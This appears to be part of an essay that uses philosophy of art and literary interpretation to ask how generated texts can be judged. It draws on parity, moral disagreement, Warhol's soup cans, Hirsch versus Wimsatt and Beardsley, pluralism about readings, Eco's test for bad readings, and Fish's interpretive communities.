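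For anyone judging texts, the dispute about parity matters less than the comparisons all sides can accept. However Mozart compares with Michelangelo, he was more creative than Talentlessi, an imagined bad painter. Similarly, a reader who can't rank Tolstoy against Brontë can still rank both above a novel whose heroine's name changes halfway through by mistake.

Baker (2014), in *The Limits of Faultless Disagreement*, makes a similar point with music. Two people who disagree about whether Mozart or Beethoven was the better composer may both seem beyond criticism, but that impression disappears if someone says that "Three Blind Mice" is better than Beethoven's Fifth Symphony. Baker uses this contrast to argue against theories on which each judgment only has to be true by the speaker's own standard, since a simple version of such a theory treats both disputes alike. The comparison with *Anna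 Karenina* is open to the same criticism, because it involves two of the most admired novels ever written. Ranking is hardest in cases like that, and most pairs of generated essays are easier to rank.

Parity is also a problem for leaderboards, which give each model a single score. Chang points out that the usual mathematics of preference cannot represent parity, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. If voters split evenly between two models, the models get the same score. The split could mean that their answers are equally good, that they are good in different ways, or that only half of the voters wanted jokes. Equal scores also imply that even a tiny improvement to one model should break the tie.

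A looser kind of grading works better. Chang's later article *Hard Choices* describes two student papers that both get a B. They are similar in quality. Sometimes one is better, but sometimes they are on a par, which means they differ in a way that favors neither, as lemon sorbet and apple pie differ in taste. An editor might likewise sort twenty generated drafts into good, usable and hopeless with some confidence, but have no sensible way to decide which of the good ones ranks fourth.

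### Whether a way of life is right

The *Tao Te Ching*, a Chinese classic traditionally attributed to Laozi, recommends yielding over force, few desires and action without strain. Some claims a model might generate about it are easy to check. For example, it would be wrong to summarize the book as advising readers to fill their halls with gold and jade, because it warns that nobody can keep such a hoard safe. Kommers and colleagues have in mind the harder question of whether the life the book recommends is the right one.

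Moral realists think that questions of this general kind can have true answers. Sayre-McCord (2013) defines the view in *Realism, Moral* as holding that people who make moral judgments are trying to report facts, and that some of those reports are true. Enoch adds in *How Is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism* that realism requires only some moral truths to be objective. A realist could therefore hold that cruelty is wrong whatever anyone thinks, and also that a quiet life suits some people better than others.

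If realists are right, a judge's verdict on Laozi may depend on assumptions in the same way that a verdict on the age of the Earth does. People once thought the Earth was a few thousand years old because of what they assumed about scripture, and that assumption was false. Showing that people answer a question from different assumptions is not enough to show that the question has no answer independent of those assumptions.

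Lasting disagreement is the reason usually given for that further step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) traces much of the modern debate to J. L. Mackie, who argued that moral codes reflect ways of life. On his account, people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, rather than the other way round. Mackie accepted that disagreement does not directly show that there are no moral facts, since scientists disagree too. The encyclopedia adds that his explanation of why people approve of monogamy could be true whether or not moral facts exist.

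The argument needs an extra premise, such as that people in favorable conditions would come to agree on any moral truth. Realists can then say that conditions have rarely been favorable. People argue about the death penalty partly because they disagree about its effects, which is not a moral question. Self-interest and prejudice also distort their views. Derek Parfit added that people have pursued ethics without religious constraints for only a short time, so it is too early to give up on agreement.

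Opponents of realism answer that some disagreements would survive even ideal conditions. They cite, for example, research on the American South, where a "culture of honor" permits harsh responses to minor insults. Ignorance of ordinary facts does not obviously explain why Southerners and Northerners differ about this. But the philosophers who use the example call their conclusion tentative, and realists reply that few people on either side have reflected systematically on their views.

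Realists also point out that the argument may refute itself. Philosophers disagree just as stubbornly about whether there are moral truths. If stubborn disagreement showed that a question had no true answer, then "there are no moral truths" would not be true either. Mackie's successors can try to explain why ethics is different, but they need a reason beyond the disagreement itself.

Disagreement can still undermine knowledge. The philosopher Sarah McGrath argues that people do not know something if others deny it and they have no more reason to think the others mistaken than to think themselves mistaken. By that test, there could be a true answer about Laozi that nobody is currently entitled to state with confidence. A chatbot that answers "thoughtful people disagree, and here are their reasons" leaves room for one side to be right, unlike one that answers "it depends on your values".

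### What surveys of philosophers show

In *Philosophers on Philosophy*, Bourget and Chalmers (2023) report how far professional philosophers disagree. They invited 7,685 philosophers to take a survey in 2020, and 1,785 completed it. The table shows the share of respondents who accepted or leaned toward each answer. Some chose more than one, and the table leaves out those who gave other answers.

| Question | Answers |
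|---|---|
| Moral realism | Realism 62.1%, anti-realism 26.1% |
| What makes acts right | Virtue ethics 37.0%, deontology (duties) 32.1%, consequentialism (outcomes) 30.6% |
| Meaning of life | Subjective 33.0%, objective 32.1%, nonexistent 16.1% |
| Aesthetic value | Objective 43.5%, subjective 40.6% |
| Capital punishment | Impermissible 75.1%, permissible 17.7% |
| First-trimester abortion | Permissible 81.7%, impermissible 13.1% |

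Philosophers agree much more about these two practical questions than about the theories meant to explain them. Most are moral realists, but only about a third think life has an objective meaning, so a good many respondents must be realists about morality but not about the meaning of life. This matters for the *Tao Te Ching*, which is at least as much about what makes a life go well as about what people owe one another.

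Little in the survey bears directly on Laozi. Its questions came from the Western and mostly English-language tradition, and only 37 respondents listed Asian philosophy as a specialty. Fewer than one in four of the invited philosophers took part. Bourget and Chalmers also decline to claim that philosophy tends to converge on the truth, and a majority could count as evidence for an answer only if it did.

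Among people who took both this survey and an earlier one in 2009, support for most views changed by less than two percentage points. Bourget and Chalmers take this as support for the common impression that philosophers seldom change their minds. The evidence is limited, because net changes can be small even when many people switch views in opposite directions.

Another survey could support Kommers and colleagues. *Bioethicists Today* reports that American bioethicists' general moral commitments predict their views on particular issues. Bioethicists are also more likely than the public to think abortion permissible and less likely to approve of paying organ donors. A panel of bioethicists would therefore probably grade a model's answer about paying organ donors differently than a panel of ordinary Americans would. But people can argue for a moral commitment and give it up, which makes it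 different from a twenty-year-old's fondness for Ovid.

Philosophy teachers regularly give high marks to essays whose conclusions they reject, because they are grading the argument. A grader can likewise mark down a generated essay in defense of Laozi for misquoting him, contradicting itself or assuming what it sets out to prove, without deciding how people should live. Grading the argument doesn't help someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave a demanding job for a simpler life. That person wants to know whether the advice is right, and could be harmed by a valid argument for bad advice.

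### Critique or celebration

The dispute about Warhol's soup cans is narrower, because it concerns what one set of paintings does. His own remarks mostly support reading them as celebratory, or at least affectionate. When the critic Gene Swenson interviewed him for *ARTnews* in 1963, Warhol said he painted soup because he used to have it for lunch, and he agreed that Pop art was about "liking things". In *The Philosophy of Andy Warhol* (1975), he praised America for selling the same Coke to rich and poor.

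These remarks are weaker evidence than they seem. Warhol was famously evasive with interviewers, and he had help writing the book. In 2018 the art historian Jennifer Sichel published a new transcript of Swenson's taped interview. On the tape, the line about liking things follows an exchange about homosexuality and liking both men and women. The magazine left that exchange out, so anyone who quotes the line as praise for groceries is relying on an edited text.

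Critics who see celebration can also cite evidence in the paintings. The philosopher Arthur Danto argued in *After the End of Art* (1997) that Pop art celebrated the most ordinary things in ordinary lives, including canned soup, by giving them the standing of high art. His evidence is the choice of subject and its respectful treatment. The cans are clean, upright and undamaged, and nothing in the pictures suggests mockery.

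The art historian Thomas Crow interpreted Warhol as critical of consumer culture on the basis of other works from the same few years. His essay "Saturday Disasters" (1987) argues that the strongest early pictures show the promises of consumer culture failing in the face of suffering and death. The most relevant is *Tunafish Disaster* (1963), which repeats newspaper photographs of a can of tuna and of two women who died after eating from a contaminated can. It is strong evidence that Warhol could see something sinister in packaged food, but more indirect evidence about the soup cans, which he painted earlier and which show no victims.

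Another approach makes Warhol's attitude almost irrelevant. Hullman and colleagues describe how art historians treat works as evidence of the conditions that produced them, for example by reading the objects in Dutch still lifes as signs of the society's wealth and morals. They add that museum visitors feel entitled to find meaning in a choice of color even if the artist insists it was an accident. On this approach, thirty-two nearly identical canvases are evidence of how Americans shopped in 1962, whether or not Warhol approved.

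Some of this disagreement is therefore about what "criticize" means. It could mean that Warhol set out to attack consumerism, which his remarks and the look of the paintings count against, though not conclusively. It could also mean that the paintings can make a viewer uneasy about the supermarket, which is quite plausible even if he enjoyed the soup. Only someone who holds that a work means what its author meant has to choose the first sense. Hal Foster, in "Death in America" (1996), went further and argued that Warhol's images of the period can be critical and complacent at once.

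This makes the soup cans different from the two novels. People who disagree about Tolstoy and Brontë may have nothing left to tell each other, but new evidence can change the dispute about Warhol, as the transcript of Swenson's tape did.

### What a request adds

Most generated outputs respond to a person's request, so people can often judge them by whether they do what was asked. The comparisons with novels, philosophy and pictures don't include such a request, so readers of Tolstoy, for example, can't judge his novels this way.

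Hume wrote that every work of art has a purpose and is better or worse depending on how well suited it is to achieving it. Oratory, he thought, should persuade, history should instruct, and poetry should please. But "please" is so broad that it gives little guidance on which poems are better. Chang similarly says that "better" is always short for "better in some respect". For novels, the respect is usually something like "as a novel", which covers many virtues, with no agreement on how to weigh them.

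A request can narrow the standards for judging a work. Even *Anna Karenina* and *Jane Eyre* are easy to rank if someone wants the one that takes less time to read, which is *Jane Eyre*. Similarly, a request for a museum label that eight-year-olds can follow rules out some drafts that art historians would admire, and it does so for any judge who has read the request.

The person who made the request can also say whether the result is what they wanted. Chang's coffee drinker knows best which cup tastes better to them, and a user has similar authority over whether a birthday poem has the tone they had in mind. But a user's satisfaction doesn't show that the output is accurate or achieves its purpose. A label that says Warhol silkscreened the cans is wrong even if the curator is delighted with it. An applicant may love a cover letter that bores every employer, but the letter was meant to get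 them an interview.

Vague requests give a weaker standard. If someone asks for "a poem about my father", a poem about tractors fails unless there is a good reason for the tractors, but a solemn poem and a funny one could both meet the request. A user who gets the solemn poem may realize that they wanted to laugh. It would still be odd to call that poem a mistake, since it met the request and the user may have had no preference until they read it. Someone judging the two poems without the user can check that both are about a father and competently written, but would have to guess which one the user would prefer. Sometimes asking the user would settle this. At other times the user has no preference yet, and two good poems may be on a par.

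The standard of fitness for purpose is incomplete in a different way when an output affects other people. A letter of condolence is for the bereaved, so how it reads to someone in grief matters more than whether the sender approves of it. The request for the letter at least indicates whose response matters, but a request for a leaflet to frighten people away from a safe medicine does not. The leaflet may be clear, vivid and persuasive, and so fit for its purpose, but the people it deceives have good reason to object, whatever the request said.

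Hume didn't think that purpose excused everything either. He held that a poem which presents vicious conduct without disapproval has a real flaw, whatever the customs of the poet's time. To apply that to the leaflet, a judge needs a view about what people owe one another, which is the kind of question that moral realists and their critics dispute. In this case, though, even a philosopher who is unsure whether moral facts exist can see that the leaflet is wrong.

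Many cases are milder. Suppose a curator asks for a label arguing that the soup cans criticize consumer culture, and the model writes a good one. The curator has no grounds for complaint, but visitors never see the request and will probably take the label as the museum's account of what the paintings mean.

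## One right reading, or several within limits

Whether the label would mislead those visitors depends partly on whether the soup cans have one correct interpretation. Monists hold that every work has exactly one. Pluralists hold that a work can have several correct or admissible interpretations, though not every interpretation is admissible. If the monists are right, a label that calls the paintings a criticism of consumer culture is either correct or mistaken, even if nobody ever finds out which. If the pluralists are right, the museum could approve both that label and one that conflicts with it.

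### Hirsch and the author's meaning

The American critic E. D. Hirsch gave monism its best-known defense in *Validity in Interpretation* (1967). Hirsch was an intentionalist, someone who thinks a work means what its author meant by it. He starts by agreeing with pluralists that the same words can mean different things. If a note on the kitchen table reads "gone to the bank", the writer may be at a cash machine or beside a river. One reader of the note is right and another wrong only because somebody wrote it and meant one of the two.

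Leschert (1992), in *A Change of Meaning, Not a Change of Mind*, sets out the general argument. Words mean something only when a person means something by them or understands something from them. An interpreter must therefore be looking for either the author's meaning or someone else's. If each reader's own meaning is the standard, there could be as many equally valid meanings as readers, and no reader could be mistaken. A reading can be mistaken only if there is a standard outside the reader, and Hirsch thought only the author's meaning could provide it.

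Hirsch separates meaning from significance to answer the obvious objection that old books keep meaning new things to people. Meaning is what the author meant by the words, and it never changes. Significance is a relationship between that meaning and something else, which can be a reader, a later period or "indeed anything imaginable". On this view, Warhol's soup cans still mean in 2026 whatever he meant by them in 1962. A visitor who sees them and thinks of packaging waste has found a significance they probably didn't have when he painted them. Leschert notes that Hirsch thought most quarrels between critics were really about which of the two to emphasize.

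Hirsch (1960), in *Objective Interpretation*, argued that nobody can evaluate a text, or work out what it means "to us, today", without first understanding its meaning. For example, a reviewer who condemns a satire for recommending what it mocks has misunderstood it, so the criticism doesn't apply to it.

Hirsch called an interpretation a probability judgment and didn't claim that interpreters could be certain. *On Authorial Intention* (Nagao, 1991) describes two tests he proposed. The interpreter checks the interpretation against the features of the text that depend least on it, then compares it with rival interpretations. Both tests are meant to keep readers from simply confirming their first guess within the hermeneutic circle.

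Hirsch's test case was an eight-line poem by Wordsworth, "A slumber did my spirit seal". In the first stanza, the speaker remembers a girl or woman who seemed safe from "earthly years". In the second she is dead, without motion or force, and the earth carries her around "with rocks, and stones, and trees". The critic Cleanth Brooks found this image of her horrible. F. W. Bateson thought she was more alive than before, because she was now part of the life of nature. Hirsch argued that no broader reading could include both. He chose Bateson's because he thought Wordsworth probably saw rocks and trees as deeply alive in 1799 and was not given to bitter irony.

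Pettersson, in *What Interpretive Divergence Can Teach Literary Semantics*, objects that Hirsch offered very little biographical evidence for this and got the date slightly wrong, since Wordsworth most likely wrote the poem in late 1798. Pettersson adds some evidence. "Tintern Abbey", from July of that year, describes a spirit that "rolls through all things", and a skating scene in *The Prelude*, written at about the same time as the short poem, has the earth rolling "with visible motion her diurnal round". In both passages the speaker seems exhilarated by the movement. Pettersson favors a qualified version of Bateson's reading, but points out that a speaker who had no fears before her death may well have some now.

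Hirsch later accepted that a thorough examination might reverse his verdict, or show that the evidence did not justify a clear choice. Monism could still be true, because a question can have an answer that nobody knows, but it is less useful to someone judging interpretations. A teacher who believes that exactly one of Brooks and Bateson is right still should not fail a student for choosing the other.

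A more serious complaint is that Hirsch assumes what he needs to prove. *Validity in Interpretation* was partly an attack on Gadamer, and an essay in *The Hermeneutics of Postmodernity* replies, more or less on Gadamer's behalf, that Hirsch never asks whether interpretation can be a science. He argues only that a science of interpretation would need a fixed object, and then supplies the author's meaning as that object. The complaint is fair, because even if readings could be correct only by matching what the author meant, it would not follow that they can be correct.

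It is also doubtful that the author's intention is the only standard for judging a reading. Some readings fail by another standard, which is what the words would have meant to competent readers at the time. In *The Aims of Interpretation* (1976), Hirsch granted that other standards are possible and that nothing in the nature of a text requires interpreters to use the author's intention. They choose it, and he thought they ought to. According to Leschert, Hirsch's moral argument was that using people's words without regard for what they meant is like using the people themselves as a means to one's own ends. That is a good reason to take care with the words of a witness or a friend, but it is less clear that anyone wrongs Wordsworth by enjoying his poem in a way he did not foresee.

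Hirsch also liked to recall a theorist who denied that correct interpretation was possible and then told Hirsch that he had misinterpreted the theorist's writings. The story is a good objection to the view that any interpretation is acceptable. But it doesn't show that there was exactly one right reading, because the theorist's complaint requires only that Hirsch's reading was wrong.

### Asking the poet

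Hirsch was arguing against a view that had dominated American criticism since the 1940s. In *The Intentional Fallacy*, Wimsatt and Beardsley (1946) held that an author's intention is "neither available nor desirable" as a standard for judging whether a literary work succeeds. They argued that a critic gains nothing by asking what a poet intended. If the poet did what he was trying to do, readers can see it in the poem. If he didn't, his letters and interviews can reveal only a plan that never got into the poem.

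Wimsatt and Beardsley did not want critics to ignore history. They counted a poem's grammar, the dictionary, and the literature that dictionary makers draw on as public evidence, because anyone can consult them. Private evidence includes what the poet told friends or where he sat while writing the poem. They placed evidence about what particular words meant to the poet and his circle between the two, and thought it could help or mislead.

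Wimsatt and Beardsley give an example from John Donne, who compares a couple's parting to movements of the earth and the heavens. One line begins "Moving of th'earth brings harmes and feares". A scholar who knew how much Donne had read about the new astronomy took this to be the earth's motion around the sun. Wimsatt and Beardsley answer that Donne was writing about an earthquake. The earth's orbit is smooth and never stops, while his lines describe something violent that is already over, since people are reckoning what it "did and meant". The scholar's knowledge of Donne's reading made the astronomical interpretation attractive, but the words of the poem count heavily against it.

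T. S. Eliot was still alive when Wimsatt and Beardsley wrote "The Intentional Fallacy," so a critic could have written to ask him whether the mermaids in "The Love Song of J. Alfred Prufrock" came from Donne. "The Intentional Fallacy" argues that his answer would have had nothing to do with the poem, because "critical inquiries are not settled by consulting the oracle." Some authors dislike such questions anyway. Goethe complained about people who asked what idea he had tried to embody in *Faust*, as if he knew it himself and could put it into words.

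Intentionalists reply that the dilemma leaves out the most common case, in which a poet successfully intends one of several meanings that the words will bear, but a reader who has only the poem can't tell which. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Art and Interpretation* explains that intentionalists therefore deny that outside evidence is redundant. A letter in which Wordsworth called his ending a comfort, for example, would be evidence for one of two readings that the poem already allows. Beardsley answered that in most cases, attention to how the parts of a work fit together will eventually rule out all but one interpretation. Critics have studied Wordsworth's eight lines for decades without narrowing them to one.

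Irony is the other hard case for Wimsatt and Beardsley. Daniel Defoe's pamphlet *The Shortest Way with the Dissenters* seemed to call for harsh treatment of Protestants outside the Church of England, and many of its first readers thought he meant it. Intentionalists say that only Defoe's intention makes the pamphlet ironic. Beardsley replied that an author must give readers some chance of noticing the irony. That requirement is sensible, but readers who had the chance and missed it were still wrong about the pamphlet, even though they understood every sentence.

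Intention can't settle everything either. If Agatha Christie had announced that Hercule Poirot was a Martian in disguise, no sentence in the novels would have contradicted her, but hardly anyone would have believed it. Hirsch required the intended meaning to be one that the words could bear. But on his view, a work is meaningless if its author intended a meaning the words can't bear, which is a strange thing to say of a poem that people read with pleasure. Moderate intentionalists avoid this by letting the author's intention decide only when it fits reasonably well with the rest of the work, and otherwise relying on convention and context. In practice, they differ little from Beardsley. Both would reject the Martian reading, though they disagree about who chooses among the readings that remain.

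### Whether two readings can both stand

The views discussed so far give pluralism little support, since Beardsley also expected most works to have one correct interpretation. The philosopher and conductor Michael Krausz gave the most careful statement of pluralism. In *Interpretation and Its Objects*, Dalke (2003) reports a talk in which Krausz contrasted singularists, who think that any work must have a single admissible interpretation, with multiplists, who think that some works have more than one. Multiplists can agree that many works have only one admissible reading, because a single work with two is enough to refute singularism. They can also reject readings as inadmissible and have reasons for preferring one of those they admit.

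Critics mostly behave as if Krausz were right. Vandevelde (2005), in *The Debate between Monism and Pluralism*, observes that they rarely say what a text means without specifying what kind of meaning they are after, and that it would be hard to argue that a feminist reading of *A Farewell to Arms* invalidates a structuralist one. Yet they also believe they are offering the best reading they can, given their aim and method. Vandevelde concludes that monism and pluralism describe different sides of interpretation. From outside, a reading is an event in a tradition, shaped by influences the reader may not notice, and there will be many such events. For the person offering it, a reading is also an act of making a claim that they must be ready to defend as true. This explains why critics can accept both theories, but it leaves open whether two critics who defend opposite claims can both be right.

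Singularists say two conflicting readings can't both be right, because accepting both would mean accepting a contradiction. The end of Wordsworth's poem is desolate if Brooks is right and not desolate if Bateson is. In standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so a critic who accepted this one would have no grounds for rejecting even the most foolish reading of the poem.

One way out is to stop calling the readings true. A review of Vandevelde's book, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Task of the Interpreter*, proposes "admissible" as the better word, because opposed readings can both be reasonable or appropriate even though they can't both be true. Alan Goldman objects, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a plausible reading is just one that is probably true. If he is right about the word, there is a limit to how plausible two rivals can be. The probabilities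 of incompatible readings can't add up to more than one:

P(Brooks) + P(Bateson) ≤ 1

Two incompatible readings could each have a probability of 0.45, but they could not both be more likely than not. A monist can accept this, since it only means that the evidence is divided. The answer that both readings are reasonable rivals monism only if "reasonable" means more than having a good chance of being true.

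Another answer is that the readings address different questions. Maxwell, in *Art as Its Own Interpretation*, discusses Leonardo's *Last Supper*. Since Goethe, most viewers have taken it to show the moment when Jesus announces that one of the disciples will betray him. The art historian Leo Steinberg argued that the real subject is the Eucharist, because Jesus sits still at the center with his arms stretched toward the bread and wine. Michael Podro suggested that the sacred meaning may need the shock of the betrayal to work. The betrayal explains the disciples' horror and the Eucharist mainly explains Jesus's pose, so the readings look incompatible only if we assume that the painting has a single subject.

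This resolves many apparent contradictions, but again does little to threaten monism. Maxwell, who argues that good interpretations differ because they answer different questions for different audiences, is himself a singularist. He holds that each work is the one correct interpretation of itself, and that everything critics write is an "adjunct" to it. This doesn't help anyone choose between the critics' interpretations. Krausz saw the underlying difficulty, that people can disagree only if they are discussing the same thing. When he asked in India about Hindu and Buddhist beliefs, Hindu scholars told him that the two groups were talking about the same thing, but the Dalai Lama said they were not.

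### Iago's aria

Pluralists therefore need a case where two readings answer the same question, conflict, and are both good. Goldman offers one from Verdi's *Otello*. The villain, Iago, sings an aria called the "Credo", which a singer can perform as boisterously defiant or broodingly sinister. Both approaches fit the words and music, but they produce different Iagos, with different relations to the other characters. Nobody can sing the aria both ways at once. Calling the aria ambiguous doesn't remove the conflict, because a deliberately ambiguous performance would be another interpretation, more subtle than either but probably less satisfying.

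Goldman thinks that both are acceptable because they bring out different values in the work, and no single performance can bring out all of them. Preferring one is a matter of taste. He avoids the contradiction by denying that "acceptable" always means "true". When two conflicting readings are equally acceptable, a critic can call each acceptable, or true relative to a way of interpreting the work, but not simply true. When only one is acceptable, as with Lady Macbeth's ambition, the critic can call it simply true.

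However, a light-hearted, humorous Credo would be clearly inappropriate, because it would not account for the words and music.

The example is strong because more information would not obviously settle it. If someone found a note in which Verdi asked for brooding, Hirsch would consider the question closed. But Goldman's 2021 revision of the encyclopedia entry puts the burden on the intentionalist to show why the intended value comes first, since people value works in ways their makers never intended.

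Even so, the aria supports pluralism about performances better than pluralism about claims. A singer has to choose one way to perform it, and two different performances don't contradict each other. But a critic who writes that Iago is defiant and not brooding makes a claim, and has to decide how to respond to a critic who writes the reverse. Generated outputs can resemble performances or make claims. A model asked for a picture of Iago has to choose one portrayal, as the singer does. If it is asked to explain his character, it will make claims, and the user might reasonably want to know that there are defensible alternatives.

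A further danger of interpreting for value is that a generous enough reader can improve almost any work. Many people consider Ed Wood's *Plan 9 from Outer Space* the worst film ever made, but read as postmodern satire it might be a classic. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the usual reply, that postmodern ideas were not available to Wood, so the flattering reading is about a film he did not make. The reply works, but it depends on facts about who made the film and when, so a pluralist who uses it has accepted a good part of what Hirsch wanted.

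### Stecker's attempt to keep both

The philosopher Robert Stecker argues that monism and pluralism are compatible, a position that the blog post *Can there be a single, comprehensive, correct interpretation of an artwork?* (2013) describes in order to attack. Stecker notes that if two statements are true, the statement that joins them with "and" is also true. All the true interpretations of a work can therefore be joined into the single comprehensive true interpretation that monists want. He also holds that some interpretations are neither true nor false. A director who treats *King Lear* as theater of the absurd is inviting the audience to imagine the play in a certain way, rather than reporting a fact about it. Any number of such interpretations can be acceptable, as pluralists hold, if they help people appreciate the play.

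The post objects that an interpretation is more than a set of sentences. Their order matters, because later paragraphs clarify earlier ones, and the whole can convey a truth even if some of the sentences are ironic or false. Joining two interpretations with "and" would destroy what made each illuminating.

That is true of good critical essays, but it doesn't quite count against Stecker, who needs the claims to be consistent, not readable. Two essays on the *Last Supper* shuffled together would make a terrible essay, but every claim in it could still be true. Stecker has more trouble saying which interpretations are claims and which are invitations to imagine something. The two readings of Iago can't both be part of the comprehensive truth, so at least one of them has to be an invitation. But a critic who has argued from the score that Iago is defiant wouldn't think she was only asking people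 to imagine it.

Stecker's distinction is still useful when the wording makes clear which kind of interpretation the model is giving. If a user asks for a reading of *King Lear* as theater of the absurd, the result doesn't have to prove that Shakespeare saw the play that way. But a statement in the output that Shakespeare set out to write absurdist drama is a historical claim and needs evidence.

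### How to show that a reading is bad

Umberto Eco, the Italian novelist and theorist of signs, offered a rule that people can use without settling whether a text has one right reading or several. In *Interpretation and Overinterpretation*, a set of lectures given at Cambridge, Eco (1990) argued that there may be no rule for finding the best interpretation of a text, but that readers can recognize bad ones. His main test was whether the text as a whole supports what a reader finds in one part of it. Kastnerová, in *Otázka mezí interpretace*, a Czech study of the limits of interpretation, describes this coherence as a criterion for falsifying readings.

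The asymmetry is partly a matter of logic. If a reading *R* implies that the text has some feature *e*, and the text lacks *e*, then *R* is false. But if the text has *e*, *R* may be true, and so may a rival reading that also implies *e*. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews article similarly says that eliminating false readings leaves open whether there is a single true one. Monists and pluralists can therefore use the same test and still disagree about how many readings will pass it.

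Even works open to many interpretations rule some out. Critics have interpreted William Blake's "The Tyger" in many ways, but Goldman points out that every acceptable interpretation has to explain why Blake's central word is one that ordinarily refers to tigers. In Wordsworth's "A Slumber Did My Spirit Seal," the line "No motion has she now, no force" rules out a reading in which the girl has recovered and gone for a walk.

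Other readings are bad but harder to rule out. Brian Caraher argued that Wordsworth's speaker is confessing to a murder. The grammar of the first line allows this, because it can mean that the speaker's spirit sealed a slumber, and the speaker sounds cold. No word in the poem contradicts the reading. But it depends heavily on the syntax of one line, and an ordinary death would explain the rest of the poem just as well. The murder is poorly supported but not impossible, and Eco's test rules out contradicted readings much faster than poorly supported ones.

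A determined reader can also save almost any interpretation by declaring the awkward lines ironic. Each rescue of this kind is a new interpretation, though, and needs support of its own. Readers who called Defoe's pamphlet ironic could point to what he intended. A reader who calls "no motion" ironic, so that the girl can go on her walk, has nothing to point to. (Stanley Fish, who held that communities of readers make poems rather than decode them, would deny that the text alone can rule out either reading.)

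### What this means for a generated analysis

Suppose a student asks a model to explain the end of Wordsworth's poem. The output might support a reading of consolation with "Tintern Abbey", or a reading of horror with the girl's stillness, and a teacher would have no good reason to mark either conclusion wrong. But if the output quotes a third stanza, in which the speaker hears the girl's voice among the trees, the analysis is wrong whatever the poem means, because the poem has only two stanzas. The analysis is also wrong if it quotes a letter that Wordsworth never wrote. Hirsch and Beardsley would both object to the letter, though Beardsley would consider it the wrong sort of evidence even if it were real.

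Invented evidence discredits the analysis that uses it, but the interpretation may still be right. If a model cites a forged letter to support Bateson's reading of the poem, a judge who finds the forgery should reject the model's argument without holding it against Bateson's reading.

An analysis can also fail by leaving too much unexplained. A model might report that the poem celebrates an active life outdoors, and accurately quote "rolled round" and "trees", but not explain why the girl neither hears nor sees. To notice the omission, a judge has to read the poem as well as check the quotations.

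Checking evidence can also go wrong when a text exists in more than one version. The 1800 text of the poem has a comma after "seal" and nothing after "force", while the 1850 text has semicolons in both places. Pettersson says the semicolons make the rhythm more staccato. If a model's output cites them as evidence of halting grief, a judge who checks only the 1800 text might wrongly conclude that the model made them up.

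A cautious model could avoid all these errors by writing that the poem explores loss and humanity's relationship with nature. Like the closing praise in the museum label, this is too vague to refute easily. It would pass Eco's test, so a judge who only looks for errors will reward vagueness. Hirsch's requirement that interpretations compete partly fixes this. An analysis of why the speaker calls the girl a "thing", and why trees come last in the poem, explains more of the poem than one that only mentions nature. It is harder to say how much more, or how to score the support for each reading.

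Summaries are easier to judge in some respects, because they can be checked against a source. Even Wimsatt and Beardsley exempted practical messages from their argument, since these succeed only if the reader correctly infers what the writer intended. If a colleague's email reads "Great, another meeting" and a model summarizes it as enthusiasm for meetings, the summary is probably wrong, and most people would say so without a theory of literature. The colleague certainly meant something by the email, whether or not the model meant anything by its summary.

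Most texts still have no single right summary. One accurate summary of Pettersson's article could describe how little evidence Hirsch gave, and another could explain why Wordsworth's other poems favor Bateson's reading. "Pettersson rejects Bateson's reading" would be false. "Pettersson agrees with Hirsch that Bateson's reading is more likely" is close to the truth, but it would be misleading as a summary of the whole article because it omits the criticism of how Hirsch reached that conclusion.

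How bad that omission is depends on the reader, as it did with the museum label. It might not matter to a student who only wants to know which interpretation Pettersson prefers, but it would ruin the summary for someone studying intentionalism. A summary that quotes a sentence Pettersson never wrote would be wrong for both readers.

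## Truth relative to a community or a standard

In *How to Recognize a Poem When You See One* (1980), the American critic Stanley Fish argued that a poem does not have its words and shape before anyone interprets it. On his view, trained readers who share a way of reading produce what they find in a text, and a reading is right or wrong only by the standards of some community. If a poem has no words or shape before interpretation, it makes no sense to check a quotation against it.

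### A reading list becomes a poem

In the summer of 1971, Fish taught two classes back to back in the same room in Buffalo, New York. The first was studying linguistics and literary criticism, and the second had spent weeks on seventeenth-century English religious poetry. One day he left the first class's reading assignment on the blackboard. It was a column of surnames, nearly all of them linguists': Jacobs-Rosenbaum, Levin, Thorne, Hayes and Ohman. He had put a question mark after the last name because he couldn't remember how to spell it. He drew a frame around the names, wrote "p. 43" above them, and told the poetry students that this was a religious poem.

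They started interpreting it immediately. Jacobs reminded them of Jacob's ladder, which leads to heaven. Rosenbaum is German for "rose tree", and they took it for the Virgin Mary, whom poets often described as a rose without thorns. They read Thorne as the crown of thorns, and Levin as both the priestly tribe of Levi and the unleavened bread of the Exodus. Ohman could be "omen", "Oh Man" or "amen". They had the most trouble with Hayes. They noticed that three names were Hebrew, two Christian and one uncertain, and concluded that the poem set the Old Testament against the New and then reconciled them.

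The students believed they were looking at a poem, so they looked for connections and hidden meanings, and found them. Their belief came before the features by which people usually suppose they recognize a poem. Fish concluded that "Interpreters do not decode poems; they make them." He reports repeating the exercise at nine or ten universities in three countries, with the same results even when people knew the names had been an assignment. He thought any list of names would work, and even an empty blackboard, which a religious reader could take for the void before creation.

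Fish argues that people have to learn to see an assignment too, in reply to the objection that the names really were an assignment and he had tricked his students into seeing something else. To see one, people need to know what a class is and that students do some of its work outside class. Similarly, when a student, William Newlin, waved his hand during a lecture, everyone in the room saw a request to speak. Someone who knew nothing about being a student might have thought he was pointing at the lights.

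Fish calls people who have learned to see things in the same way an interpretive community. In *Stanley Fish*, a later interview, he told Scott Parker that *Star Wars* fans would not count as one, because he meant people whose training has shaped what they notice, not people with a common interest. Since interpretation depends on this training, and nobody invents a private way of reading poems, he also denied that it is arbitrary. The students interpreted a name like Thorne using methods they had learned from teachers.

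### Two critics and a tiger

In *What Makes an Interpretation Acceptable?*, Fish compares two critics' readings of William Blake's "The Tyger", which asks who made the tiger and whether he also made the Lamb. Both critics answered with complete confidence. Kathleen Raine argued in 1954 that the tiger stands for a predatory selfishness, so the maker of the Lamb cannot have made it. As part of her evidence, she cited the word "forests", which she said Blake always used for the fallen natural world. Ten years later, Hirsch cited the same word to argue that the poem celebrates the tiger's holiness. To him, "forests" suggested tall, straight forms and a world as orderly as the tiger's stripes.

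Both critics wrote that there could be no doubt. Fish says that they can't both be right, but that nothing in the poem could decide between them, because each critic's interpretation had already determined what "forests" was evidence of. He argues that when one reading replaces another, critics have adopted new assumptions that make the facts look different. In this sense, communities of readers produce the facts they appeal to.

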